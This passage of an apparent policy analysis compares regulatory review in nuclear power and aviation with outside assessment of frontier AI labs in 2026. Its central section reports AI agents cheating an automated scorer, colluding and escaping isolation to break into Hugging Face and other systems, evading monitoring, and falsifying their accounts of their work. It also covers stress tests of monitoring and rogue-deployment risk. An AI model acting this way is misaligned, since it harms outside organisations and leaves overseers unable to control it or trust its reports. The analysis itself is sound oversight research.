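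Changes after the first decision caused trouble in all three cases. Mitsubishi made Unit 3's generators more precisely than Unit 2's, which left the supporting bars pressing on the tubes about half as hard. Roughly 160 tubes in each Unit 3 generator rubbed against their neighbours, compared with two tubes in all of Unit 2. Two later NRC inspections of Unit 3 didn't include the generators in their samples.

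An incident can also reopen a decision, and the response can still be too weak. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to handle the fault but let the MAX keep flying. The agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second MAX crashed 132 days after the Lion Air flight.

### What failures can't measure, and the case for delegation

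Investigators studied these cases because something had gone wrong, and nobody held hearings about the thousands of plant changes that worked as planned. The cases can therefore show how a lighter path fails, but not how often. San Onofre is the one prominent failure among the 53 plants that replaced their steam generators without an amendment, which would be a rate of about 2%. Six other plants obtained an amendment first. Even if their replacements were just as likely to fail, there would be an 89% chance that none of the six did, so a clean record there would be almost no evidence that full review helps.

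The pathogen figures have the opposite gap, because no one independently checked the proposals that agencies didn't refer. The panel reviewed three projects, but nobody can tell how many it should have reviewed.

There are serious practical reasons to delegate. If the NRC spent even 100 hours on each of the 49,000 yearly decisions, it would need around 2,700 full-time reviewers, most of them examining minor changes. Waiting for approval can also be risky, because equipment such as San Onofre's old generators keeps wearing out. Operators and manufacturers know their own designs better than a regulator does. The FAA argued that its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", in a statement quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

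The former head of the NRC's reactor office made a similar argument, noting that San Onofre's reactor had shut down safely as designed and that a review of 12 years of inspections had found 138 problems with section 50.59 decisions, all of low safety significance. This is reasonable evidence that operators don't routinely use the rule to hide serious dangers, but weaker evidence about rare cases, because the figures come from the same kind of inspection that had passed San Onofre's file in 2009.

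## What outside assessors have found at frontier AI companies

The inspectors who passed San Onofre's file in 2009 judged a design from its paperwork. Most outside assessors of frontier AI have instead tested the model itself over an internet connection, without seeing the monitoring, permissions and working practices around it inside the company (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). In 2026, developers gave a few assessors more internal access, and the assessors found weaknesses that the developers hadn't known about.

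### Reading a risk report and testing the safeguards

Since October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks its models pose, judging whether the evidence Anthropic presents supports its conclusions. METR had published five of these reviews by early November 2026, three on sabotage or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) and two on the automation of AI research. NPR reported that the latest review, which covered Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development, had prompted concern in the field and calls for new regulation.

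In March 2026, METR went beyond reviewing documents and tested some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks trying to get past these systems, with substantial access and Anthropic staff available to answer questions. According to METR (2026), he found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Anthropic's risk report on its Opus 4.6 model describes many of the systems he tested, and none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the report's main claims.

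METR had published its review of the same risk report two weeks before it announced these results. The review and the test together are the closest thing on record to a comparison between checking a document and testing the safeguards it describes. The test revealed specific faults that Anthropic hadn't known about and that a reader of the report could hardly have found. But the faults didn't overturn the report's conclusions, so an outsider deciding whether to approve Opus 4.6 might well have made the same decision without the three weeks of testing.

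In October, METR announced a similar exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned behaviour by its internal agents. They also found new vulnerabilities.

A broader but less detailed assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether a company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

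The companies had no right to approve that report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. They could still redact their own confidential information, and any of them could have left the project partway through without METR telling readers. METR acknowledged that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it needs good relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant to the risk. METR relies on AI companies for future invitations, which creates a weaker form of the pressure on Gujarat's auditors, who depended on factories for their fees.

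### Tests that reached other companies' systems

METR's report came out in May. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability, and other developers soon reported similar failures. Charnock and colleagues list the main ones:

| Developer | What its models did during tests of hacking ability | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compromised Hugging Face's live systems | The models escaped their isolated environment and evaded monitoring |
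| Anthropic | Gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations, in three incidents | Misconfigured test environments let the models reach the internet |
| Meta | Compromised another company's systems, according to an August news report | A misconfigured test environment let the model reach the internet |

All three companies had taken part in METR's assessment earlier in the year, but it covered agents working inside the companies, not how the companies isolated their hacking tests. Rein's exercise at Anthropic covered only some of the company's monitoring and security systems. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses at OpenAI and Anthropic caused harm before the affected systems had received meaningful independent scrutiny.

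In each case, nobody outside the company had to approve the test plan, the isolation or the monitoring before the company told a model to start hacking.

Outside testing doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had also gone beyond their limits in tests run by two other organisations, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security testing firm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access but hadn't clearly told the agents how they could use it. It counted 19 unauthorised events, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another developer's models. It noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour. At Irregular, a configuration mistake connected the test environment to the internet, and a model broke into a real website that it treated as part of the exercise.

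Hacking tests caused these incidents, so an outside approver that orders more of them would need to set containment standards for the testers as well as the developer.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI understood it. The Decoder reported that at least a week passed after the first bad behaviour before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The models had also compromised login credentials on four other platforms.

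OpenAI then brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research. The visit was meant to last two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face that grew out of AI agents cheating on a test. Mistakes in the test had made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7% of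 the records examined, agents had falsified small parts of their account of what they had done.

The Decoder had earlier described the agents as trying to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded instead that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since they already had a way to produce passing answers but believed the scorer would reject them. Guarding the answers more carefully would therefore have left the main reason for the attack in place.

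It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have worked out alone, because its own investigation was still running, its staff were answering the outside assessors' questions, and its report used the assessors' findings.

OpenAI also limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It didn't ask them to judge how it had handled the incident or whether its planned repairs would work. Charnock and colleagues add that they couldn't question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

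The return visits improved the investigation. After the investigators complained that their data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a fuller set. On the last visit, the investigators learned that a word they had taken for the stage of a project was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had stopped after the original two days, they would have published that mistake or left the matter out.

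METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from redactions it noted in the text. It stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and said this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

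### Why testing before release couldn't have caught this

OpenAI's technical report on the July break-in confirms that the company never meant to release the model most responsible. But two capable outside teams had examined another of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, at almost exactly the time it was taking part in the attack. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation on 26 June, twelve days before the agents began exchanging messages. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, lists a separate assessment of the model in *Scheming research*. That assessment looked for strategic deception and sabotage, and appeared in OpenAI's system card on 9 July.

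Both teams may have judged the model correctly. An assessor who tests one model through an outside connection can't tell whether the developer's own test environment is fully isolated. Such a test also wouldn't normally show what happens when a thousand agents with impossible tasks find each other.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the argument more generally. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use and what staff do after an alert. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it supplies the kind of assessment it recommends, but the July incident supports its point about procedures.

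To have a chance of catching the problem, a review would have had to examine the test itself, including how many agents would run at once, what separated them from each other and from the internet, and who would stop them. Reviewers might also have checked a sample of the tasks and found that some were impossible. It is uncertain whether they would have noticed the particular gap that the agents used.

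### Pauses that the companies chose

OpenAI decided for itself when to begin and end its training pauses in August and September. It announced the August pause two days after METR and Redwood's last visit, but there is no sign that the assessors asked for it, and they had no power to order one.

OpenAI's work around the second pause is a point in favour of internal review. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company rebuilt its containment and then had its strongest models attack it. The models found ways out of the strengthened isolation, new routes to the internet, and ways for supposedly separate tasks to communicate. OpenAI itself thus found the same general kind of weaknesses that were behind the July attack. But it used a large amount of computing power and was acting after two embarrassing failures, and neither would be true of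 a team checking a routine project.

Alongside its article *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), EconoTimes reported that Anthropic would delay its next frontier pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January 2027. Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model. An embedded assessor could test the model during those two weeks, though METR's two stress tests each lasted three weeks.

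In the decision rule from the theory section, D is the cost of waiting for an outside review. But a review would also save the developer some delay if it prevented an incident that led to pauses like these. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Charnock and colleagues.

### What the November pilots allow

OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced on 16 November, are much larger than the earlier ones. The two stress tests and the summer investigation together took about 63 working days of assessors' time, assuming five-day weeks. Apollo's pilot alone, with six people for four months, comes to roughly 500.

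Apollo Research and Transluce describe the terms of their own agreements in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the work by METR and by Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

| Assessor | Scope and length | Access | Publication |
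|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice; six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data, monitoring records and some staff | Two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second test of monitoring is planned | Saved versions of the model, and training, testing and monitoring records from that run | Findings, once OpenAI has removed confidential material |
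| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; selected tests and safety case documents | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

None of the four can order OpenAI to stop a training run or hold back a release. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. That committee can reportedly halt a release, and an assessor's warning could lead it to do so.

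METR has the most freedom to direct its own work. Within the chosen training run, it sets its own priorities and can change its experiments as it learns more. Transluce may ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse few requests.

Redaction rules vary between agreements. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

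Transluce keeps editorial control of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because the model most responsible for the July break-in was one of these. If Transluce found the same tendencies in another prototype, the Safety and Security Committee would read about it in the unredacted report, but nobody outside OpenAI would, so the public couldn't tell whether the committee had acted on the warning.

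The assessors' independence also varies. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also notes a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that mainly advises the developer's researchers is closer to a specialist consultant than to an auditor.

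### The promise of employee-like access

OpenAI had promised more than this on 12 September, when Sam Altman pledged that it would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that month that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed these commitments at the end of the month, but warned that the evaluations might achieve little if the evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

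Critics think the pilots fall well short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which would probably make an employee with a complaint about management hesitate to come forward.

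Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He has a grievance against OpenAI, but he also knows better than most people what outside investigators need from it.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It points out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek formal confirmation of what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose for their importance to key safety claims. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its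 commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

Caution is reasonable because people who work inside a company overhear things and see systems unrelated to their assignment, and some of that knowledge would help a competitor or an attacker. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, vetting them and making them wait before they join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must similarly wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols also include a cooling-off period.

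OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that this was one of seven principles for outside assessors that the company published in September. A short delay is sensible if a report would help attackers, but it would be harder to justify for a finding about model behaviour that nobody could exploit.

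The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept its promise. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements, states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It is less certain that full access would reveal much more, because extra access sometimes added little in the earlier experiments with AI auditors.

A narrow scope is a bigger problem than limited access. Apollo set out to examine training, evaluations and internal use. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo could not determine whether OpenAI's models misbehave when staff use them. Apollo has at least been able to tell readers this. The pilot has months left to run, and Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that a fuller assessment should follow in early 2027.

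Anthropic has promised more, because Amodei committed to a continuing arrangement rather than a pilot, but there is much less to judge so far. Between Amodei's pledge and early November, METR's published work at Anthropic consisted of two reviews of the company's August risk report and a pre-release evaluation of its model Opus 5.5. These are useful, but they are the older kinds of assessment.

### Would insiders have found the same things?

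Both stress tests, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, found new vulnerabilities. That is encouraging for supporters of outside assessment, but two tests are a very small sample. Even if only half of such tests found anything new, there would be a one-in-four chance that both of these did.

The developers also chose to take part. A company with poor safeguards has more reason to keep assessors out, so the results could understate how much outsiders would find at other companies. In METR's four-company assessment, a fifth company could have joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding, without readers ever knowing.

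"New" means only that the developer didn't know about a weakness when the outsider found it. Rein spent three weeks working full time on breaking Anthropic's safeguards. An Anthropic employee with the same time and instructions might have found just as much, in which case the benefit came from the extra effort and not from independence. OpenAI's tests of its rebuilt containment suggest that insiders who try hard can also find many weaknesses. Researchers who run a blind auditing game know which flaws they have hidden, but nobody has a complete list of the real weaknesses at Anthropic or OpenAI.

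A developer could easily improve this evidence by listing every weakness it knows about and giving the sealed list to a third party before the assessors arrive. Suppose the list has 20 entries and the assessors find 10 weaknesses, four of which are on the list. They have then found a fifth of the known weaknesses. If they also found a fifth of the weaknesses the developer missed, their six new findings imply that it missed about 30, of which 24 are still hidden. The catch rate c, the share of missed hazards that outsiders find, would be 0.2.

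The true rate would probably be lower, because weaknesses that insiders have noticed tend to be easier for outsiders to notice too. But even a rough figure would be better than the guesses that anyone estimating c has to use now. For minor faults, the developer could also withhold a random half of the assessors' findings from its own team for a month and count how many the team found on its own. It should never do this with a fault that could cause serious harm.

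### Finding a weakness and preventing harm

No outside assessor at these companies has had the power to refuse consent, so there is no record of what happens when an assessor refuses. Even many new findings therefore wouldn't show that outside approval prevents harm.

In its May report, two months before the break-in, METR warned OpenAI and the public that internal agents might be able to run without permission on a small scale. Nothing required OpenAI to respond to the warning before running more agents, and the July test went ahead. The warning was about a somewhat different danger, so acting on it might not have stopped the attack.

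Requiring approval would have prevented the July break-in only if reviewers had examined the test beforehand, found the gap in its isolation and considered it serious enough to withhold consent. The stress tests suggest that skilled people can find such gaps within weeks, but provide no evidence on whether reviewers would then withhold consent. METR judged that Rein's findings didn't severely undermine Anthropic's risk report, and an approver who read them might reasonably have let the work continue. Conditions of approval may also have limited effect. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

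Assessment without approval could also prevent much harm if developers act on the findings. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses that Rein found without anyone forcing it to. In the decision rule, the value of adding a veto depends on a, the probability that the developer fixes a finding voluntarily. Knowing only that Anthropic patched "some" weaknesses isn't enough to estimate a. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors publish detailed reports at least every quarter, including recommendations that the developer hasn't yet addressed. The developer would publish its own plan and report its progress. A year of such reports from two or three companies would show how often serious findings go unfixed and how long developers keep running their models in the meantime.
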